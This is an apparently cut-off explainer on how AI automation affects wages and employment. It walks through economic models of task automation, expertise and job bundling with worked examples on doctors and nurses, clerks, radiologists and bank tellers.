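AI can raise doctors' pay even in Acemoglu's world, which has no nurses. Pay per worker is 2(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), which doesn't depend on the number of workers, *a*. With *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.2, a doctor's highest pay would rise to 1.2. Acemoglu gets a pessimistic result when the AI is expensive or splitting the job is costly. When there are nurses too, even a mediocre AI can help someone, because nurses start from 0.6, while doctors may start from 1.0.

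The two models differ less in how automation works than in who is in the labour market. Agrawal and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for diagnosis, since the United States has about four registered nurses for every doctor. They also cite the economist Michael Webb, who found that verbs common in machine-learning patents, such as "detect" and "classify", are common in the tasks of relatively well-paid workers. If AI mostly takes over scarce skills, there will usually be many people who lack those skills and could benefit. Acemoglu's assumption would suit a skill that nearly everyone has, such as driving.

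### Four more assumptions

Besides holding the price of treatment fixed, the model assumes that the AI's seller makes no excess profit, that the AI does all of task 1, that the law lets nurses use it without a doctor, and that only people can do task 2.

**AI sold at cost.** If the AI costs 0.4 per diagnosis to supply but only one company sells it, that company could raise its price to just under 0.57. Nurses would then earn barely more than 0.6, and the company would take nearly all of the 0.24 that each nurse could have gained. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave open whether AI's owners will have enough market power to capture the benefits.

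*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) studies the same problem for a whole economy, in a model where people have to build the AI. As AI improves, wages fall for workers it can replace, rise faster than total output for the engineers and researchers who build it, and rise in line with output for everyone else. If a monopolist sells the AI, the price is higher and firms adopt less of it. The replaced workers' wages then fall less and the builders' wages rise less, but the economy produces less. In the diagnosis example, a high price would likewise protect doctors but hurt nurses and patients.

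Jackson and Kanik count doctors and nurses among the workers AI does not replace, so both groups gain in their model. They sort people by occupation, whereas Agrawal and colleagues split the doctor's job into tasks and let AI take over one of them. The same technology can therefore help doctors in one model and hurt them in the other, even if both models make the same assumptions about what AI can do.

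In the most favourable case above, AI does all of task 1, there is no licensing, *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.2 and everyone can earn 1.2. Now suppose the law requires a doctor to spend half an hour checking each AI diagnosis. In two hours, a doctor can check enough diagnoses to keep two nurses busy. Together, the three of them treat 3 cases, pay 0.6 for the AI and have 2.4 left.

The third nurse would like to join them but has no doctor to check the diagnoses, so competition between nurses keeps their pay at 0.6. The two nurses receive 1.2 between them, and the doctor can earn the other 1.2. The doctor can earn as much as they would without the law, but the nurses get none of the gain. The four workers' total falls from 4.8 to 3.0.

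The arithmetic is the same without such a law if the AI can do only half of the diagnostic work in each case. In both situations, the doctor's time limits how many patients the industry can treat, so doctors still earn a premium for their skill. If a check took only six minutes, one doctor could supervise all three nurses with time to spare. Doctors would then compete for the checking work, and nurses could again share in the gain. The outcome for nurses depends on how much of a doctor's time each patient still takes, which we couldn't learn by measuring the AI's accuracy.

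This gives doctors a financial reason to favour strict supervision, though they may also have good medical reasons. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend loosening occupational licensing as part of a pro-worker policy, but Gans remarks that doctors would hardly see this as pro-worker. Evidence from clinics is needed to establish whether nurses have in fact taken over diagnosis.

Nurses gain because each additional AI diagnosis requires an hour of human care (task 2). If a machine could provide that care for less than 0.3 an hour, employers would have no reason to hire nurses for it, since a nurse can earn 0.6 for two hours of work elsewhere. Nurses would then lose the work that automating diagnosis had given them.

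## Why does it matter which of a job's tasks is automated?

In the diagnosis example, a machine takes over the hardest part of a doctor's job. Machines often take over the easiest part instead, which can have the opposite effect on the people who do the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, show the difference with two kinds of American clerk. In 1980 accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this routine work in both jobs.

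| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−31%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned 9% more per hour than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than inventory clerks. Neither an exposure score nor the wage equation for tasks on a line would have predicted this, because both jobs were full of routine tasks.

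Autor and Thompson's explanation is based on the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks still had to count, stock and weigh things, which took less training than the work they had lost.

### Who can do what is left

The model behind this explanation ranks all expertise on a single scale. A worker can do any task up to their own level and none above it. Employers cannot split a job, so whoever holds it must be able to do every task that machines don't do. Autor and Thompson give the example that most professionals file their own travel expenses, because only the traveller knows what the money was for. Once a machine can do a task, workers no longer need the expertise for it.

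Imagine ten workers, one on each rung from 1 to 10, and a job whose hardest task is on rung 6. The five workers on rungs 6 to 10 qualify for the job. It also includes easier tasks and some work, such as greeting customers, that any person can do but no machine can.

If machines become able to do the tasks on rungs 1 to 3, the job still needs someone on rung 6. The same five workers qualify, but each now produces more and their pay rises. If machines then reach rung 6, only work that anyone can do is left. All ten workers qualify, newcomers enter, and pay falls to the level of other jobs open to everyone.

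In this model, automation moves up the ladder from the easiest tasks to the hardest. Pay in a job therefore rises with each advance until machines can do the job's hardest task, and then drops suddenly. The machines' share of the work barely changes at that point, but many more people can now compete for the rest. With Autor and Thompson's illustrative values, machines do 40% of the tasks in a job halfway up the ladder when pay drops. Their equations imply that if the number of workers in that job then doubles, pay falls by 22%, holding the rest of the economy fixed.

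This gives four predictions, two about pay and two about employment.

| Tasks that machines take over | Expertise in the remaining work | Pay | Employment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job's harder tasks | Lower | Falls | Rises | Inventory clerks |
| The job's easier tasks | Higher on average | Rises | Falls relative to other jobs | Accounting clerks |

A task is "harder" or "easier" relative to the other tasks in the same job. Working out prices may be the hardest task an inventory clerk does and one of the easiest an accountant does, so software that does it can lower clerks' pay and raise accountants' pay. In the diagnosis example, doctors are like the inventory clerks, and nurses are the newcomers.

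### Harder work and more work

Both the number of tasks in a job and their difficulty can change. If machines take over some of a job's tasks, the displacement effect reduces demand for labour, so pay and employment fall together.

If machines remove the need for expertise, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Making the job's tasks harder should therefore raise pay and reduce employment, whereas adding tasks should raise both.

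Wages should rise after either of these changes, but we can tell which one has happened by also looking at employment. This is why Autor and Thompson test wages and employment together.

### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

They first used the words in official job descriptions to infer how much expertise each task required. Specialists invent words for things they often discuss, such as "elasticity" in economics, and other people rarely meet those words. If a task can't be described without unusual words, it is probably specialised.

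The word frequencies come from a teachers' guide that covers 140,000 words in 60,000 samples of school and college reading. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears in only a few subjects. "Pernicious" is also rare, but people use it in law, medicine and journalism, so it is little help in identifying a text's subject. On the frequency scale, ten points represent a tenfold difference. "Luminance" is about 30 points from "color", so it is roughly a thousand times rarer. A task's score is the average for its words, and a job's score is the average for its tasks.

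The method makes some odd mistakes. "Mop" looked like an expert word until Autor and Thompson adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. Even after that adjustment, dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. The method also underrates managers, because phrases such as "improve efficiency" use ordinary words. Yet the scores alone account for 32% of the wage differences between occupations in 1980 and 49% in 2018, and they still predict pay after adjusting for workers' education.

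Autor and Thompson next compared the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with the 2018 version of O*NET to find out which tasks had disappeared. Because the two sources usually describe the same task in different words, they used an OpenAI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They chose the cut-off for a close match by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. For file clerks, for example, punching data onto cards disappeared and entering data into computer systems appeared.

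Suppose a job has four tasks that score 1, 1, 3 and 5 for expertise, an average of 2.5. The average rises to 3 if machines take over a task that scores 1, and falls to about 1.7 if they take over the task that scores 5. The job loses a quarter of its tasks either way, so the researchers can separate the effect of losing tasks from the effect of losing expertise.

### What happened to pay and employment

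Autor and Thompson's test covers 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure expertise in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely occupations differ. For example, electricians score about 0.9 standard deviations above the average job. The estimates imply the following changes relative to other occupations.

| Change in the job | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
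| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

All four signs match the predictions. A job's pay tended to rise if it lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and to fall if it lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. For employment, nearly all the evidence comes from the tasks that jobs lost.

The effects of changing expertise are small compared with what happened to the two kinds of clerk, because a job's average expertise changes slowly. Clerical work became more expert faster than any other broad group of jobs, but by only about an eighth of a standard deviation over four decades. At the estimated rates, that would raise pay by about 2% and reduce employment by about 6%. Changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Unless accounting clerks' work changed far more than other clerical work, most of their 39% pay rise had other causes.

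Cause and effect could also run the other way, since an employer who has hired better workers may give them harder tasks. To deal with this, Autor and Thompson used only the 1977 descriptions to predict how each occupation's average expertise would change if every routine task vanished. Routine tasks made up half of the tasks in those descriptions, but two-thirds of those that later disappeared. Relative pay later rose in the occupations where they predicted a gain in expertise, and fell where they predicted a loss. This helps to explain the old puzzle of why computerisation reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently lowering their wages.

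The same test is much less convincing for employment. Across the full sample, a predicted gain in expertise had no detectable effect on the number of workers. A clear negative effect appeared only when the researchers dropped telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators, whose jobs automation and foreign trade had largely eliminated. They had already excluded typists, bank tellers and postal carriers because every task in those jobs counted as routine, so the calculation had no remaining tasks to score.

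Leaving out the four occupations makes sense because the model assumes that every job includes some work that only people can do. But someone using the model in 1980 would not have known which jobs to leave out. So a forecast that automation will open a job to more workers is reliable only if we already know that the job will survive.

### Did the accounting clerks gain?

Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above one, so if bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, customers buy over 10% more of it. They also assume that machines are much better than people at the tasks they take over, which rules out "so-so" automation. In their illustration, a unit of capital does fifteen times as much of an automated task as a unit of labour.

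These assumptions make the prediction for inventory clerks more striking, because experts can lose even when demand is strong and the technology is good. The assumptions are more questionable for accounting clerks. If companies need only a certain amount of bookkeeping, they will need fewer clerks when each one works faster, whatever happens to expertise. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in employment.

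Weak demand would normally reduce pay as well, so it cannot explain the accounting clerks' higher wages by itself. It could if the mix of workers also changed. Suppose an office has six junior clerks who earn $11 an hour and four senior clerks who earn $16, for an average of $13. If software replaces the juniors, the average rises to $16, a 23% increase, although nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in the workforce from changes in what a given worker earns. Their results suggested that both mattered, but were too imprecise to show how much.

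The model doesn't explain why half a million accounting jobs disappeared. In the model, a job's hardest task determines who qualifies for it, whereas the data measure the average difficulty of its tasks. When machines take over easy tasks, the average rises but the hardest task stays the same, so the same people qualify. The model then predicts constant employment in that job and growth elsewhere. Real employment could fall if junior clerks had done only the easy tasks, but that would mean employers could split the job after all.

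The evidence is stronger for inventory clerks. Growth in warehousing could explain why there are more of them, but on its own it should have raised their pay. More jobs at lower pay is what we would expect if more people could do the work.

### Doing the remaining tasks well

Automation might also raise pay without making a worker's tasks harder. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) argue in *The Remainder Effect* that when machines take over some tasks, doing the remaining ones well becomes more valuable, because a mistake in one step can spoil the whole product and the worker's step now affects more output. Autor and Thompson leave this effect out of their model by assuming that everyone who qualifies for a job is equally productive in it.

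Their example is weaving in nineteenth-century America. Power looms did most of the work, but weavers still replaced empty bobbins, straightened the edges of the cloth and repaired broken threads. Most weavers were young women considered unskilled, yet a new weaver's hourly output quadrupled in about a year. As machines took over more tasks, mills gave each weaver more looms to tend.

If a skilled weaver keeps each loom running 90% of the time and a novice 80%, the skilled weaver's advantage is worth a fifth of one loom's output with two looms and three-fifths with six. Mills therefore had more reason to pay for skill as weavers took on more looms, and weavers' real wages rose substantially. The labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98% over the century, and Bessen and colleagues attribute about a quarter of that fall to better work by the weavers.

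They looked for the same effect in modern job advertisements. They treated a jump in a firm's hiring of software developers as a sign that it was investing in its own software. After such a jump, firms asked for more skills of every kind, whether or not the job required a degree. Firms also offered higher pay to most groups of workers, after adjusting for the type of job. But advertisements describe only the people a firm still wants to hire. The researchers also found signs that software had displaced manual workers, so the firms may have been paying more to fewer people.

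### Different skills in the same job

The ladder also assumes that someone who can do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. It can't represent a nurse who is worse than a doctor at diagnosis but better at helping patients cope with stress. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) instead gives each worker a separate skill level for every type of task, so two people in the same job can fare differently when a machine takes over part of it.

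In their model, a worker's pay depends on their skill in each task, weighted by the time the job gives to it. When a machine takes over a task, its weight falls to zero and the others grow in proportion. If a job's tasks take up 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time and the first one goes, the other three take up 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The effect on one person's pay is roughly

% change in pay ≈ effect on the whole occupation + (share of time on the automated task) × (average skill in the other tasks − skill in the automated task)

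where skill is on a logarithmic scale and the average uses the new weights. The first term combines the displacement and productivity effects, and is the same for everyone in the occupation.

Suppose two lawyers each spend 20% of their time on documents, and the first term is zero. The first is 65% more productive than average with documents and average at everything else. The second is average with documents and 65% more productive than average at everything else. When a machine takes over the documents, the first lawyer's pay falls by about 10% and the second's rises by about 10%. If documents took up 40% of their time, the first would lose 18% and the second would gain 22%. Higher exposure therefore makes the change in pay larger for both lawyers but doesn't determine whose pay rises.

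To apply this to real jobs, Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET into 38 types. They used a language model to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time, and checked the method against a German survey in which workers reported their own hours. Workers spend more than half their time on a single type of task in only two occupations.

Nobody records people's skill at 38 types of task, so researchers inferred it from the pay and job changes of about 6,000 Americans between 1979 and 2018. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write. People differed much more in their skill at processing records than at physical labour. Automating office work should therefore affect people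 in the same job more unequally than industrial robots did.

In the 2025 version of the model, AI fully automates the processing and analysis of records. People who entered office jobs because they were good with records tend to leave and earn less. Those who stay, such as financial clerks who are better with customers, tend to gain. The biggest gains go to people who enter the exposed occupations from outside, because weak record-keeping skills no longer hold them back. Average pay in those occupations rises even though the people who were in them at the start lose on average.

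The model probably exaggerates the gains from changing occupation because it has no switching costs. Only 18% of its workers stay in the same occupation from year to year, compared with 63% in the data. The model also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed.

In a revised paper with the same title, Freund and Mann (2026) let prices adjust and found that moderate exposure helps workers on average, high exposure harms them, and low earners gain more than high earners. In slides presented in June 2026, they explain that the new version automates part of every exposed task instead of all of one. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable.

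Under the revised assumptions, the largest gains and the largest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose stay because the jobs they would be most likely to move to also become less rewarding for them. Both versions project different outcomes for people in the same job, but the revised one no longer projects that those who stay gain and those who leave lose. The projections use ratings of what language models can automate, which researchers made partly with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer systems can do more of the tasks that the projections leave to people.

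Both versions also assume that employers keep a job's tasks together. The second lawyer gains from automation because the firm used to make her spend a fifth of her time on documents. If the firm could have given all the documents to the first lawyer, the second would already have been spending her whole week on the work she does best, and the machine would have freed none of her time.

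## When can a machine take a task without taking the job?

Whether a firm can give all the document work to one lawyer depends on the cost of separating it from the rest of the work. That cost also affects whether a machine can do the document work without the lawyer.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) builds a model around this cost. A job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The firm can use the AI to help a worker who still does both tasks, or let the AI do its task alone and pay the worker only for the other one. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the job is a "weak bundle", and it becomes narrower as AI takes over a task. If separating them is costly, the job is a "strong bundle". AI then improves the work, but the worker still provides the whole service and keeps a larger share of what customers pay for it.

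Suppose a customer service call costs $10 of an agent's time, and 70% of that time goes on routine questions that AI could answer for $1. If the firm could split the call for free, it would pay $3 for the agent and $1 for the AI. But the call switches twice between routine and delicate matters, and each time the agent has to catch up. If catching up costs $1 each time, the split call costs $6, so the firm automates the routine part. If each catch-up costs $4, the split call costs $12, and the agent keeps the whole call. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the job's exposure score is the same.

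Agents may keep their jobs even if the bundle is weak. At $1 per switch, each call still needs $5 of an agent's time, half as much as before, so the firm needs fewer agents unless it handles at least twice as many calls. Garicano and colleagues likewise find that AI replaces labour in weak bundles only if demand for the product is inelastic enough.

### What holds tasks together

Garicano gives three reasons why separation can be costly in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*:

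- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine call may turn out to involve a much harder problem. A customer service company in Hangzhou has used a specialised AI model for two years but still needs human agents, and a senior manager there said that constant switching between them and the AI would cost too much.
- **Spillovers.** Doing one task can make a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
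- **Responsibility.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure. Clients and regulators want someone they can hold liable.

Better AI could weaken some of these ties. A system that listens to the whole call could brief the agent in seconds, which would make switching easier. Liability depends on courts and legislators, so it may stay the same however good the AI becomes.

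*Workflows and Automation* examines cases where people learn one task by doing another. A programmer might keep writing routine code, even if a machine could do it, because it helps her understand the system she has to design. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way has little effect on output, because workers still do some of them for practice. Automating the rest has a larger effect, because workers no longer need the practice.

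Garicano's main example of a weak bundle is the travel agent's job. Websites could search for flights and issue tickets without an agent, and employment of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. Those who stayed moved into luxury travel and charged fees for planning trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the machine taking the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part. But average pay would also have risen if agencies had simply dismissed their lowest-paid staff.

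Garicano contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now employs 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their employment will grow 5% through 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. Garicano notes that accountants interpret tax law for a particular client, sign audits and carry the legal risk.

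This is plausible, but researchers could easily call a bundle strong just because the job survived. The accountants' work also requires more expertise, which could explain the same difference. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure separation costs before a technology arrives, for example by timing how long agents need to catch up on a call.

### Spending the freed time on what remains

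If a worker keeps the job after some of its tasks are automated, they have more time for the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies how much that extra time is worth. It builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the product.

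Take a job with four tasks, and suppose each is as good as the share of the day that the worker spends on it. A worker who divides the day equally does each task at a quality of 1/4, so output is

(1/4)<sup>4</sup> = 1/256 ≈ 0.0039

If a machine does one task at quality *q*, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the others, and output becomes

*q* × (1/3)<sup>3</sup> = *q*/27

This is higher than before if *q* is above 27/256, or about 0.105. The worker reached 0.25 on that task, so a free machine can be worth using even if it is less than half as good. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

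Firms may also have to automate several tasks before any of the machines pays for itself. Suppose a perfect product is worth $1,000, and each machine has a quality of 0.5 and costs $30.

| Tasks automated | Share of the day on each remaining task | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | $3.91 | $3.91 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $18.52 | −$11.48 |
| 2 | 1/2 | $62.50 | $2.50 |
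| 3 | 1 | $125.00 | $35.00 |

One or two machines leave the firm worse off than none, but three are clearly worth buying. A worker now does the last task perfectly, and a fourth machine would replace that worker but do the task half as well. Output would then be worth $62.50, and the machines would cost $120.

This job would score at least 75% on an exposure measure, yet the worker is more valuable than before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. As with the weavers, pay can rise because good work on the remaining task is worth more.

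The focus mechanism is weaker if extra time brings diminishing returns. In the example, doubling the time spent on a task doubles the quality of the work, but few people would write a report twice as well by spending twice as long on it. If quality grew only with the square root of time, the machine would have to be 65% as good as the worker, instead of 42%.

*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer to collect payments. This supported the prediction that automating one task makes workers put more effort into the other. But scanning is easy to speed up, and the result may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

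In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the model to argue that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. A firm has much more reason to invest if that is the job's only remaining task, because it then saves the whole wage bill, whereas if 19 others remain it still has to employ someone to do them. Imas is therefore more worried about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants' jobs have higher exposure scores.

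The number of tasks in a job depends on how finely a researcher divides the work. Someone still has to inspect a self-driving truck and secure its load. If depot staff can do this cheaply, the truck may replace the driver, however many tasks the researcher lists.

### Handing over several tasks at once

Firms can also automate several consecutive tasks together. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a fixed sequence of tasks. They call a task "augmented" if AI does it and a person checks the result, and "automated" if nobody checks the result before the AI moves on. This differs from the usual meaning of augmentation, since the AI does the task in both cases.

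One of their examples has three tasks. The times below are in minutes, and the worker repeats each attempt until the AI succeeds.

| Task | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check the AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each task is considered separately, the worker should do tasks 1 and 2 by hand and use AI for task 3, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But the AI could do all three in a row, with the worker checking only the final result. It succeeds on 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, of attempts. Each attempt takes four minutes of the worker's time, so the expected total is 15.6 minutes. The firm gives task 2 to the AI, even though the worker is better at it, because doing it by hand would interrupt the sequence.

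This assumes the worker can spot a failure anywhere in the chain from the end result, and that checking three tasks takes no longer than checking one. If each check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would be slower than the original plan. A mistake in the data behind a polished report could easily take longer than that to find.

The order of tasks also matters, because only neighbouring tasks can form a chain. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring in an earlier version of the paper. A lecturer can ask AI to do the background research, find examples and draft the slides, which the lecturer then checks. A tutor does similar things between exchanges with a student, and so can hand over less at once. Workers in two jobs with equal exposure scores can therefore use AI to very different extents.

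To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with data on how people use Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks within an occupation, so they asked a language model to supply it. Tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than they would by chance, although the average run of these tasks was only 1.45 tasks long. In comparisons of similar tasks across occupations, a task was about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to involve AI if a neighboring task did.

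The researchers also predicted that AI use would be lower where exposed tasks were scattered. They found no significant effect across O\*NET occupations, but they did find an effect across 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Those processes cover less of the economy, and the researchers had to infer AI use by matching each step to a similar O\*NET task. The results support the idea of chains but don't show that a task's neighbours caused firms to automate it.

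### Who gets the tasks that are left

Once AI has taken over some tasks, a firm can combine the rest into new jobs. In the longer-run version of the model by Demirer and colleagues, a worker's wage reflects every skill the job requires, even when the worker is using only one of them. A firm with broad jobs therefore pays for skills its workers aren't using, but dividing the work into narrower jobs means more time spent handing it over.

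Suppose a report needs an hour of analysis, which requires skill worth $60 an hour, and an hour of writing, which requires skill worth $20. One person who does both earns $80 an hour. If two people share the work, the analyst has to spend 72 minutes explaining the findings to the writer.

| | One person does both | Two people, including the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $160 | $152 |
| AI cuts the analysis to 15 minutes | $100 | $107 |
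| AI leaves an hour of checking that needs only $20 skill | $80 | $64 |

Before AI, two jobs are cheaper than one. If AI makes the analysis faster, one broad job becomes cheaper, because the firm pays for the analyst's unused writing skill for less time. If AI makes the analysis easier, two jobs remain cheaper, because the person explaining the findings now earns less. AI could also shorten the handover, which would favour narrow jobs. The model doesn't predict whether jobs in general will become broader or narrower.

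Autor, Levy and Murnane studied two departments of a large American bank after it introduced digital images of cheques. One department divided the tasks that computers had not taken over into narrow jobs, while the other combined linked tasks into more complex jobs.

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) adds that the outcome depends on how people operate the machine. If it has a standard interface that anyone can use, automation tends to split a job. If operating it requires knowledge the worker already has, the job may widen. AI can also change jobs without automating anything, by making it easier for one person to pick up where another stopped.

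Gans also finds that protecting a bundle can save the senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task. Suppose a law firm has a junior who reviews documents and a partner who advises clients. The firm buys AI that can review documents, and a rule requires whoever advises the client to run it personally. The partner's job is now safer and slightly broader, but the junior has nothing left to do. Without the rule, the junior might have run the AI. Garicano and colleagues' claim that bundling protects jobs therefore applies to the person who holds the bundle, but not necessarily to that person's coworkers.

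Direct evidence on how AI changes bundles of tasks is scarce. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, studied job postings on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Postings that involved AI asked for slightly more tasks than others, and for more combinations of tasks that clients rarely requested before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same line of work and month. These postings may just be for new kinds of project, such as adding a chatbot to a shop's website. The findings don't show that employers have redesigned existing jobs, or that freelancers earn more per hour.

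### Why are there more radiologists than in 2016?

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. These products look for tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help to draft reports. Radiologists also check findings against patients' histories, decide how urgent they are, discuss them with other doctors and sign the reports.

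The number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather" in the title, has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and that radiologists will work with AI.

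Radiologists still read the scans, so their experience is mostly evidence about AI that helps with a task. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes the task over, so it gives little support to the conclusion that a strong bundle saved them. Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that when AI automates some of a doctor's tasks, the doctor spends more time on the rest. But radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), one doctor told Issue Number One that AI forced him to make more decisions every day, and he complained of false positives.

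Rising demand could explain why radiologists are still employed even if the bundle were weak. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and imaging has become faster and cheaper, partly because of AI. If the number of scans rises by 25%, AI has to cut the time per scan by more than 20% before hospitals need fewer hours of reading. Rad AI, a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, says it saves doctors close to an hour per shift, which would be about 10% of a ten-hour shift.

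The number of radiologists also depends on how many the country trains and how many leave the profession. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale study that counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise from only 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to stagnant funding for training posts, early retirements and growing numbers of scans.

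In a shortage, hospitals hire nearly every radiologist they can find. AI could have greatly reduced the number they wanted, leaving fewer vacancies but the same employment. So we can't use the growth in radiologists to measure how much work AI has saved. We would also expect high pay when demand grows faster than the supply of doctors.

Regulation has a separate effect. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Garicano might count this rule as part of what makes the bundle strong. But if the government changed the rule, knowing the patient would be just as useful to the person reading the scan.

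In an experiment with professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that information about the patient's context improved their performance, which supports the idea of spillovers between tasks. AI predictions did not help on average, because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

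A hospital could therefore split the work by patient instead of by task. The AI would handle, from start to finish, the cases it reads best, and radiologists would handle the rest. Radiologists could lose work this way even if the tasks within each case form a strong bundle. If AI took 40% of scans, the total number of scans would have to rise by two-thirds for hospitals to need as many hours of reading from radiologists as before.

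## Does cheaper work mean fewer workers?

When a product takes less labour to make, employment depends on how much more of it people buy, as with radiologists and scans.

### Halving the labour

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts from the fact that an industry's employment equals the quantity customers buy divided by the quantity each worker makes. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and competition keeps the price equal to cost. If a technology halves the labour in each unit, the price also halves. If the elasticity of demand is *e* at every price, purchases rise by a factor of 2<sup>*e*</sup>. Each unit needs half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

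2<sup>*e*</sup> × 1/2 = 2<sup>*e* − 1</sup>

| Elasticity of demand | Purchases | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

All the money goes to workers at a fixed wage, so employment rises only if customers spend more on the product in total.

The effect on employment doesn't depend on how the technology saves labour. Suppose a shirt takes two hours to sew. A better tool might let the tailor do every step twice as fast, or a robot might do the steps that take up one of those hours. In the production meaning, the tool augments the tailor and the robot automates the work. Either way, the shirt now takes one hour of labour, and if both technologies cost next to nothing, employment changes by the same factor. The two technologies can still affect pay differently, because the robot may take over the steps that required expertise.

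Most technologies cost money, so the price falls by less than the labour does. If the tool or the robot adds 20% of the old price to each shirt, the price falls by 30% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 15% instead of rising by 41%, and keeping every tailor employed would take an elasticity of about 1.9. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall at all, and employment halves whatever the elasticity.

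### Bank tellers and two technologies

The United States got its first cash machine in 1969 and had about 100,000 by 1990, according to Conversable Economist (2015). *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) showed that teller jobs did not disappear as the machines spread. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife.

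According to Bessen, a branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers and cost less to run, so banks opened more branches. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, banks must have 50% more branches to employ the same number.

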